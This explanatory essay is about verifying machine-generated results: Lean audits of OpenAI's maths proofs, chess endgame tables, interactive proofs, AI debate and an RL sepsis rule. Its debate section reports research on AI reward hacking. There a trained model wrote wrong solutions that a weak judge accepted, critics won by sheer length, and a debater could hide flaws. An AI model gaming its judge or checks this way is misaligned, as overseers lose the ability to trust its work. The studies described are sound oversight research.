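A reader can check Strassen's method with one page of algebra. Two of his seven products are a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂, where a₁₂ is the entry in row 1, column 2 of the first matrix and b₁₂ is the same entry of the second. Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, the top-right entry of the answer. The other three entries take only a little longer. Because the calculation uses letters rather than numbers, it covers all of the infinitely many possible matrices at once. Pass's identity has the same form but is much too large to write out, so readers have to check his instructions for building it.

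The upper and lower bounds therefore both need proofs, and they differ only in degree. To accept the upper bound, a reader has to follow one construction, and anyone who finds OpenAI's hard to follow can use a simpler one. A proof of the lower bound has to rule out every construction, including those nobody has thought of.

In October, Amanov and colleagues gave a partial result. They proved that combining the ingredients of the upper bound in any way its proof allows can never give an exponent below 9/4. But somebody might still have found better ingredients. Before November, the known lower bounds showed only that multiplying matrices takes at least some constant times n² multiplications, such as 2.5n², which is compatible with an exponent of 2. Aaronson had not expected proving a lower bound with any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving that P ≠ NP.

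### Why no algorithm can do better

On 24 November, OpenAI released its 111-page proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which assumes that some algorithm has a lower exponent and derives a contradiction.

The contradiction comes from a different task, testing whether all the words in a list are different. A tensor network can do this. It is a calculation built from connected small tables of numbers, each handling at most three bits. Sorting gives one such network, since it puts equal words next to each other. The supposed algorithm would make it possible to shrink the network repeatedly. But another theorem sets a minimum size for these networks, even when one network tests many lists at once. Enough rounds of shrinking would bring the network below that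 minimum, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

The number 9/4 comes from a geometric argument that assigns values to tensors. The value assigned to information shared between two places behaves like the distance between them. Matrix multiplication involves three places, and the critical arrangement puts them at the tips of a tripod whose arms have length 1. Each pair of tips is 2 apart along the arms, so the three distances add up to 6. In *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, Zhou (2026) gives the value of one bit shared by all three tips as 8/3, and 6 divided by 8/3 is 9/4.

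This outline gives a reader little reason to believe the theorem, because the proof depends on whether the shrinking works, and most of the 111 pages are about that. A reader can't check the theorem by expanding a short identity or trying an example.

### What the Lean version covers

OpenAI also formalised the result in Lean. Maier read the short file containing the formal statement and found it clear. The file defines a program as a fixed list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counting as one step. The program's outputs must equal the entries of the product for all possible inputs, as an exact algebraic identity. The theorem is that the exponent for such programs is 9/4 over every field, which covers both the upper and lower bounds.

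These programs cannot divide, whereas the paper's theorem allows division. The difference is small, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The paper also makes a more precise claim, which the Lean version leaves out, that multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n ≥ 2. Both versions are about arithmetic on whole entries, so neither rules out a faster method that manipulates the binary digits of particular numbers.

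When Maier wrote on 30 November, he knew of no independent run of the Lean check and no public assessment by a specialist. Within a week, Go Check Yourself, a website that audits solutions to open problems, had published an independent check, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), last updated on 5 December. Its auditors rebuilt all 257,771 lines of the proof without OpenAI's build scripts, then checked the result with two separate programs, one in C++ and one in Rust. Both accepted it. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps.

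The audit also answers one of Maier's concerns, that the paper depends on other new manuscripts. The paper cites two of them for the minimum size of the networks, but the Lean version proves that result itself.

### What specialists have made of it

Specialists started using the lower bound before anyone had published a full human review. Zhou, a researcher at Tsinghua University, treats 9/4 as established and builds a much more general theory on it. Aaronson assumes that any proof released directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, though he thinks it might take years to understand such proofs. The two independent checks are better evidence for the exponent than either of these reactions.

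Human readers found a consequence of the theorem about lists of words that neither Lean nor OpenAI had flagged. Go Check Yourself cites a *New Scientist* article of 4 December in which Or Zamir and Ryan Williams pointed out that the theorem also applies to ordinary Boolean circuits, which are built from simple yes-or-no gates. Any circuit that tests whether all the words in a list are different must therefore grow faster than the list itself. Researchers had been trying to prove a result of this kind since the 1970s. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI had noticed this. The paper does contain the step from networks to circuits, in ordinary prose, so the model had written the result down but people had missed its importance.

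OpenAI had not formalised that step, so *Go Check Yourself* gives a Lean proof of it. The minimum circuit size is roughly the length of the list times some power of its logarithm. The proof shows that this power is greater than zero but doesn't give a value for it.

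## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: the cost and limits of checking

The proof that matrix multiplication has exponent 9/4 covered a single theorem and had a complete Lean version, and outsiders checked it within two weeks. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was much harder to check because it consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

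*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) surveyed the release four days later. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 in the release and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which seldom offer anything as short to check as the three formulas that refuted the Jacobian conjecture.

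The share with Lean proofs rose from 42% on 9 October to about 45% by 12 November. The first figure is from *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, and the second is from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena. The rise is approximate because some sources count papers and others count results.

By 9 October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. None had Lean code. Another fourteen needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

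Some of the most ambitious results had no formal proof. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists Lean proofs for counterexamples to two conjectures of Kaplansky about algebras built from groups, but none for the Hilbert–Smith conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Papers in the release also depend on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a reader must also check those results to verify the theorem.

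### How mathematicians responded

Johan Commelin directs the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains the main library of mathematics in Lean. He told Quanta Magazine that some of the formal proofs appeared to establish weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only part of the result, though he had not confirmed this himself. Human experts have to read the Lean code to check whether it proves what the paper claims.

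Mihalis Dafermos of Princeton University, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, complained that several papers in his field were too vague to count as verifiable proofs, so he couldn't point to a specific flaw. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found new ideas in a paper about a three-dimensional tile, but said it was "unnecessarily difficult to read" and nowhere near publishable.

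Others were more positive. Jeremy Avigad, who directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, thought the release clearly included major advances. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as "raw data" for now rather than results.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of more than 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of OpenAI. It described releasing so many files at once as "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". An algebraic topologist, whom Quanta Magazine did not name, complained that mathematicians now had to check everything OpenAI produced or concede that it had proved all these conjectures. Litt's suggestion avoids that choice, since nobody has to accept or reject raw data, but it doesn't help someone who has spent years on one of the 372 problems and has to decide whether to carry on.

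### From the claim to the verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) describes two gaps in any computer check. The first is between the claim in words and the formal version given to the computer. The second is between that formal version and the computer's verdict, and it is the only one a proof assistant closes.

Suppose a paper claims that the shortest path through a certain maze is less than 10 metres long. To check this in Lean, someone might define the set of lengths of all paths through the maze, then state that the set's greatest lower bound is less than 10. Lean's kernel could accept a proof of this statement even if the maze had no path through it. The set would then be empty, and because every expression in Lean must have a value, the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers is 0 by convention. Since 0 is less than 10, the formal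 statement would be true. The proof would be valid, so running the kernel again would give the same result.

To check that a formalisation matches the claim in words, a reader has to compare their objects, their conditions, the order of phrases like "for every" and "there is", and their exact conclusions. The reader also has to check that everything the claim mentions exists, and the maze example fails this check.

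Many mismatches in OpenAI's release are easier to spot. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, in about 38 out of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but Leech and colleagues were too generous in describing 42% of the results as having a "complete" Lean certificate.

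The same question came up in December, when OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spheres. A single space that is topologically the same as the ordinary sphere but has a different smooth structure would refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one such counterexample. The papers also claim infinitely many, which that proof doesn't cover.

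Authors can make this kind of comparison much easier. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), which builds on OpenAI's work, has an appendix that lists what its Lean code proves and what it leaves out. The appendix also notes a small mismatch in one formal definition, which requires a graph to have degree at least 7 where the paper requires 5. According to the appendix, this is harmless because every random graph in the paper has a larger degree.

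### When the formal proof takes another route

A Lean proof can establish the right theorem without confirming the written argument for it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that the two versions do not correspond. In one estimate, the Lean version uses *m* + 5 derivatives where the written one uses *m* + 4.

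This matters more to a reader who wants to learn the method or reuse a step than to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem and the kernel accepts a proof of that statement, the theorem holds even if the written argument is flawed.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Resolving the ambiguities is in general harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in all cases. This result concerns the worst case, so a very good automatic translator is still possible. Programmers can tell that many programs stop, and mathematicians can agree on what many sentences mean.

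The second gap isn't fully closed either. The Xena post mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a kind of bug that could make it accept a false proof. Checking a proof with several independently written kernels reduces that risk, but all of them would accept the maze proof.

### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

OpenAI had released a smaller set of ten results on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof. One of them refuted a conjecture about groups that Alain Connes proposed in the early 1980s. A group is a collection of moves that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, called its group von Neumann algebra, but the algebra may lose some information about the group. Connes conjectured that the algebra loses nothing when the group is infinite and has two technical properties, ICC and a form of rigidity called Kazhdan's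 property (T). Two different groups of this kind would then never have the same algebra.

An algebra can lose information about the group it is built from. For example, the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a group if we add them with carrying and drop any third digit. Then 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four 01s to get back to 00. They form a different group if we add them without carrying, because then any number plus itself is 00. But both groups have the same algebra, which consists of lists of four complex numbers that multiply entry by entry. These groups are finite, so they do not refute the conjecture. OpenAI's "binary-carry" construction attaches two infinite collections to one rigid group. In the first, adding any element to itself gives zero, while in the second, some elements reach zero only when four copies are added together.

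J. L. Nielsen responded with a paper arguing that the disproof was invalid. The paper had reached its seventeenth version by 13 September, when theHigherGeometer quoted its abstract. Nielsen traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code and described "two independent paths to failure", formalised both objections in Lean, and concluded that the conjecture was still open.

Both sides now had Lean files that compiled with no "sorry", the keyword that marks a missing step. Lean's rules should never allow a proof of both a statement and its opposite, so unless Lean had a bug or someone had added an axiom, at least one side's files did not prove what their author said they did. Compiling the files again could not show which side was wrong, so somebody had to work out what the formal statements meant.

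OpenAI seems not to have replied publicly to Nielsen. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports on a project that collected reviews of all ten results, with only one for the Connes result. That reviewer judged the main construction sound and found mostly problems of notation and exposition. This is modest support for the result, and the audit does not discuss Nielsen's objections.

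Other counterexamples provide better evidence. Shuoxing Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W∗-superrigidity*, gives two groups that differ from OpenAI's. OpenAI changes the collection that it attaches to the rigid group, whereas Zhou keeps both parts the same and changes only how one acts on the other. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, before OpenAI announced anything. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives another pair. If either argument is right, the conjecture is false even if Nielsen found a real gap in OpenAI's argument.

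The dispute ended with the conjecture refuted, but apparently no one ruled publicly on Nielsen's two objections. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that Zhou's pair does not confirm OpenAI's full claim of an infinite family of such groups. All the counterexamples involved AI. Zhou found his mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools, then checked and revised the argument himself. Levent Alpöge reported that Claude Fable had solved five of OpenAI's ten problems, including this one, in a day without internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his account in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

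Specialists had little reason to resist the result. According to Zhou, they already thought the original conjecture was too broad and had moved on to a narrower version about groups that come from geometry. His counterexample doesn't affect that version.

Critics can also check the wrong statement. An early review in the Sienickis' project claimed that another of the ten proofs, about quantum games, contained an error. A formula in the proof used a bar over a symbol to indicate a probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the symbol's meaning to a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it when they looked at the original.

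### What it would cost to check everything

The hours in this example are invented. Suppose a release has 700 papers, and an expert needs 40 hours to check one in full and two hours to read a formal statement with its definitions and compare it with the paper. Suppose also that 45% of the papers have Lean code, as in OpenAI's release by November, and that 13% of that code (close to 38 out of 290) fails to state the main theorem.

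| What the experts do | Hours |
|---|---|
| Read all 700 papers in full | 28,000 |
| Read only formal statements, if all 700 papers had faithful ones | 1,400 |
| Read the 315 formal statements that exist, then read in full the 41 papers whose code misses the main theorem and the 385 papers without code | 17,670 |

One person working 1,700 hours a year would need more than 16 years for the first option and less than one year for the second. The third option is the realistic one, and it saves only 37% of the work. Nearly all the remaining hours would be spent on papers without Lean code.

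Two hours may be too long or too short, depending on the theorem. One of the October papers takes 199 pages to prove that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the existing definition of the function in Lean's library, so an expert could read it in minutes. For the August results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* puts the reading at twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. A theorem about newly invented objects takes longer because the reader also has to check each new definition.

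Without formal proofs, checking a result can cost as much as finding it. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost between $100 and $1,000. The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. There were about two papers per problem. If a reader spent 40 hours on each paper at an invented wage of $100 an hour, checking both would cost $8,000. Checking also requires the right specialists. For some papers there may be only a handful, and they never agreed to do the work.

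### Which costs AI can reduce

AI can now write most of the formal proofs. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It took eleven days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran the checks himself. People wrote only one line of the Lean, the statement of the theorem, which is the part that has to match the theorem's intended meaning.

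Individual mathematicians can do the same with their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper. If OpenAI or anyone else formalised the rest of the October release, the entries in the third row of the table would be much closer to those in the second.

AI is less dependable at judging whether a formal statement means the same as the original. Eigner and colleagues cite a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on AI to check that the meaning was preserved. Many of the formal statements were wrong. One cause may be that the AI keeps revising a translation until Lean accepts it, and a slightly different statement is sometimes easier to prove. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a response to the October release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues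 (2026) warn that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

Some safeguards take little work. Eigner and colleagues suggest settling the wording of the claim before any software runs, then having an AI translate the formal statement literally back into ordinary language so that a person can compare the two. Another test is to remove a condition that ought to matter and run the check again. If the proof still passes, it never used that condition. In the maze example, a literal translation would include the greatest lower bound of a set, and a careful reader might ask whether the set could be empty.

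They also say that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of a faithful translation, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way. That seems too strong, since some kinds of error become less likely when several systems translate a claim separately and get equivalent statements. But agreement can't settle what an ambiguous sentence means. In "The largest value is 0.37", the number could be exact or rounded, and the two readings need different proofs. Normally a reader could ask the author which one was intended. When an AI wrote the paper, there may be no one to ask, and whoever wants to use the theorem has to decide which version they need.

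## Two bishops against a knight: a machine claim tested by playing against it

Someone who doubts a claim about a game can test it by playing. In 1983 a computer analysis contradicted chess authorities about an ending they had considered settled since 1851. The evidence was a table of positions too large for anyone to read through.

In this ending White has a king and two bishops, one on light squares and one on dark, and Black has a king and a knight. If White captures the knight safely, White can force checkmate by a well-known method, so the result depends on whether Black can keep the knight. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz thought White usually wins, but they also published a set-up that they believed would let Black draw, with the knight one square diagonally in from a corner and Black's king beside it.

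John Roycroft, editor of the chess magazine EG, noted in its 1983 article *A Prophecy Fulfilled* that every authority since had agreed with them. He himself had found a partial objection in 1972. White could drive Black out of the corner, but Roycroft couldn't tell whether Black could then rebuild the set-up in another corner.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, best known for designing the Unix operating system, asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to examine with his chess computer, Belle. Roycroft suggested this one. Belle's analysis showed that White wins from almost every position, including Kling and Horwitz's, apart from a few in which Black can draw quickly. In the worst case White needs 66 moves to win the knight. (Roycroft warned that the figure might be 67, but later tables give 66.)

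Roycroft sorted Belle's moves into five phases. In one, White spends about 23 moves stopping Black from rebuilding the set-up. The manoeuvres were in no book, and Roycroft found them extremely slow and mysterious. He wrote that computers in such territory "should not be trusted blindly", but he found the demonstration convincing.

The result also led the world chess federation, FIDE, to change its rules. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and this ending has no pawns. FIDE therefore raised the limit to 75 moves for this ending and five others. Haworth (2003), in *Endgames' EGTs causing rule changes*, dates the change to 1988, while Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, gives 1989. In 1991 another computer analysis found that a rook and bishop can need 223 moves to beat two knights. According to Haworth, FIDE then "gave up the chase" and in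 1992 restored the fifty-move limit for every ending. A defender who starts from one of the hardest positions can therefore still get a draw today, even though the table correctly lists the position as lost.

### Working backwards from the end

A simpler game shows how to compute such a table. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing an empty heap has lost, while one facing one, two or three counters wins by taking them all. With four counters, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses. With five, six or seven, the player wins by leaving four, and with eight the player loses again.

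The chess program starts with the positions in which White has just given checkmate or safely captured the knight, and marks them as won. It then works backwards, using two rules:

- If it is White's turn, the position is won if at least one move leads to a won position.
- If it is Black's turn, the position is won if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a won position.

The program applies these rules repeatedly until no new positions qualify. The round in which it marks a position gives the length of the win. White can't force a win from any position still unmarked at the end.

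Each bishop can stand on 32 squares and each of the other three pieces on 64, so there are at most 32 × 32 × 64³, or about 268 million, arrangements. Either player may be about to move, which doubles the maximum to about 537 million positions. The program deals with each position only once, however many different games pass through it.

The heap game has a short certificate as well as a table. The winning player always leaves a multiple of four, by answering one counter with three, two with two and three with one. It is easy to see why this works for a heap of any size. Roycroft's five phases usefully describe how the bishops win, but they don't specify White's move in every position, so White still needs the table.

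### Why beating one defender is not enough

"White wins" means that White can eventually capture the knight however Black replies at each move. A sceptic can test this claim by playing Black and trying any defence, and a single successful one would refute the table.

A sceptic's defeat proves much less. If Black had only two reasonable replies at each of 66 moves, there would be 2⁶⁶ (about 7 × 10¹⁹) possible games, and the sceptic has lost one of them, perhaps by playing badly. But experts had predicted a draw from Kling and Horwitz's set-up, so a loss from there is better evidence against them than a loss from a random position.

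A complete check goes through positions rather than games. Suppose the table gives every won position a number, the most moves White will need to win. The checker must confirm that whenever it is White's turn, some move wins at once or leads to a position with a lower number. Whenever it is Black's turn, every legal move must lead to a position in the table with the same number or a lower one. If all the entries pass, the number falls each time White plays such a move and never rises after Black's, so Black can't escape by repeating positions.

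This takes one pass through the table and requires a correct program for the rules of chess, but the checker doesn't have to trust the program that made the table. *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, by Hurd and Haworth, reviews past errors in endgame tables and ways to guard against them. *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, by Hurd, uses a proof assistant to derive tables from the laws of chess. It covers every ending without pawns that has four pieces, counting the kings, which is one fewer than here.

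Spot checks take less work but can miss a serious error. A sceptic who tested 1,000 entries at random would almost certainly find an error if 1% of the entries were wrong, but would have only about a 1 in 537,000 chance if a single entry were wrong. That one entry can be enough to make the result wrong, because the program may have used it to calculate thousands of others.

### Interactive proofs

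In the 1980s computer scientists found a way for spot checks to catch even a single lie. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The checker picks questions at random, and each false answer forces the prover to give another false answer, until the checker reaches a question it can answer itself.

Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of 2x + 3y + xy over every way of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 11. The checker first asks for the sum over y alone, with x left as a letter. The correct answer is 5x + 3, which gives 3 when x is 0 and 8 when x is 1, and these add up to 11.

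A prover who claims that the sum is 12 has to send some other line, such as 6x + 3, which gives 3 and 9 at x = 0 and x = 1. The checker then picks a random value for x, say 417. The prover's line gives 2,505, but putting x = 417 into the original formula and adding the results for y = 0 and y = 1 gives 2,088. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker chooses from 1,000 numbers, the false claim passes with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

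Adding four values directly would have been easier, but sixty unknowns give 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, values. After fixing the first unknown at 417, the checker still has far too many values to add, so it asks the prover about the second unknown, then the third, and so on. After sixty rounds, nothing is left to add, and the checker evaluates the formula once. When no unknown is squared, as in this formula, a checker that picks from a million numbers each round will accept a false sum with probability at most 60 in a million.

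Lance Fortnow and three colleagues devised this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using memory below some fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. IP contains the questions for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time checker that the answer is yes whenever it is, and no prover has more than a small chance of doing so when it isn't. The theorem is that the two classes contain the same questions. These include everything in NP and co-NP, and questions about who wins a game whose length is below some fixed power of the board's size.

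The checker does little work, but the prover may have to do an astronomical amount. The question must also be precise enough for both to turn into arithmetic, which rules out most disagreements about medicine or economics.

### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. A rival system asks the difficult questions, so debate does not need arithmetic. If two perfect players played a single game of chess, the result would settle whether White wins under perfect play, and a spectator would only need to know the rules. Irving and colleagues proved something similar for debate. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts.

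*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes one step, and the argument narrows until it depends on which version of a library is installed. A human judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

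Real debates involve imperfect debaters and judges who already have opinions. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. The experiment involved 507 people, and about half of those in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic.

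| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People advised by one AI, which argued for one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups that read a debate, then voted, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge of a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge of a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate clearly moved people towards the truth. But individual judges ended up only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would have been right half the time. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment with claims about COVID-19, also found that debate made people more accurate, by 6.9 percentage points, and that one-sided advice did not. In that experiment, AI judges imitating people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of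 the time, against 70.1% for the people themselves, so it isn't settled whether AI judges are worse than people.

Debate might also be useful for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge deciding its rewards. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic, it reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%.

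This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early runs its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. However, some errors take more than the permitted 150 words to explain.

### Flaws that nobody can find

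The most serious theoretical objection to debate is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice claims a lorry's cargo weighs less than ten tonnes, and supports this with a list of weights for its 1,000 crates. Bob knows the total is too low, but he has no time to weigh every crate. The judge will weigh one crate of Bob's choice. If Alice has falsified a single weight, Bob will almost certainly pick the wrong crate and lose, although he is right. Alice may not even know which weight is wrong. The problem also arose unprompted in debate experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

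The best reply so far is a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Instead, he gives each of Alice's statements a probability of being true, and Alice has to pick one where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob might give each weight a 99.7% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is then only about 5%, so he can reject the total. Alice can't win unless she knows where his estimates are off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average without much more computing power than a dishonest Alice.

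But the same answer would defeat an honest Alice whose 1,000 weights were all correct, because she could only object that each 99.7% should have been 100%, and that difference is too small to win on. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, Alice could drive the loaded lorry over three separate scales, so that one bad reading wouldn't matter. Some true claims may have no stable argument that anyone can find, and the protocol rejects those. That loss seems acceptable when the judge is a person making rough estimates, but the stability requirement would exclude a long mathematical proof in which every step has to be right.

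The theorem needed a correction because an earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that human judgement on the smallest questions is correct. Experiments suggest that much depends on this assumption. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges decide whether solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles were right, with or without a critic. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale for three of five pairs of models. It made no difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had written rather than check it.

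A judge can run a program on the input that a critic names, just as a chess player can see whether the knight is still on the board. But if two AIs disagreed about a diet, they might narrow their dispute to whether the volunteers in an old study had reported their meals accurately, and the judge would have no way to find out.

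## Septic shock: an AI treatment rule that differs from doctors' practice

In 2025 a computer model produced a rule for treating septic shock that differs from what most doctors do. All the evidence for the rule came from the records of patients whom doctors had treated as they saw fit. A doctor can't check the rule by treating the same patient twice, the way a chess player can set up a position again and try another move.

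In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the response also widens the blood vessels so much that blood pressure drops and the brain, kidneys and heart get too little blood. About 30% to 40% of patients die. While antibiotics treat the infection, doctors raise the blood pressure with drugs that narrow the vessels. The first choice is norepinephrine (noradrenaline). The usual second drug is vasopressin, a hormone whose levels are often low in septic shock. Adding vasopressin lets doctors give less norepinephrine, which can harm the heart at high doses. But vasopressin can also cause harm, for example by cutting off blood to the fingers or the gut.

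Doctors don't agree on when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The 2021 international guidelines suggest adding it when norepinephrine isn't raising blood pressure enough, and note that some doctors start it once the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.25 to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). According to CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, guidelines are vague about the timing because no randomised trial had identified the best moment.

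### How the rule differs from practice

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), looked for a better rule for when to start vasopressin, using the records of 14,453 patients at 232 American hospitals. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five hospitals in California, then tested its rule on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere. The table compares the rule with what doctors did for those 10,217 patients. All rows except the first give medians at the time vasopressin was started.

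| | Doctors | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate in the blood (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule differs from doctors' practice mainly in how many patients would get vasopressin. The timing differs by only an hour, and in the Boston records the rule would have started the drug later than the doctors did.

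Doctors also differed from each other. They started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.14 in the California hospitals and 0.6 in a group of Pennsylvania hospitals, so the rule's 0.20 is well within the range of existing practice. But the rule would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, and doctors gave it to no more than 48% in any of the datasets.

### Learning from other people's decisions

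In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. Experimenting on patients could harm them, so the program built by Kalimouttou and colleagues learned from the results of doctors' decisions.

The researchers divided each hospital stay into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours. For each hour, the model received the patient's blood pressure, lactate (which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen), norepinephrine dose and other measurements. It chose only whether to start vasopressin, not how much to give or when to stop.

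*OVISS*, a review on the intensive care website The Bottom Line, describes the scoring. A patient's death subtracted 20 points. Each hour of survival added one point, and a fall in the organ failure score added three. Falling lactate, a falling norepinephrine dose and a recovery in blood pressure each added one point.

The program then estimated what each choice was worth in each situation, using the rule

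value of a choice = points this hour + 0.99 × value of the best choice next hour.

Suppose waiting would earn 3 points this hour and leave the patient in a state worth 25, while starting vasopressin would earn 2 points and leave the patient in a state worth 30. Waiting is worth 3 + 0.99 × 25 = 27.75 and starting is worth 2 + 0.99 × 30 = 31.7, so the rule is to start vasopressin. The values for the next hour depend on the hour after that, so the program begins with rough guesses and repeatedly recalculates them from the records.

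This works less well where doctors nearly all did the same thing. If they hardly ever gave vasopressin to patients in a certain state, the program has to estimate the value of giving it by extrapolating from patients in other states. Some of these estimates will be too high, and the program picks whichever choice has the highest estimate. The Bottom Line objects that the program was not penalized for choices that no doctor had made in the same situation.

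### Patients whose care matched the rule

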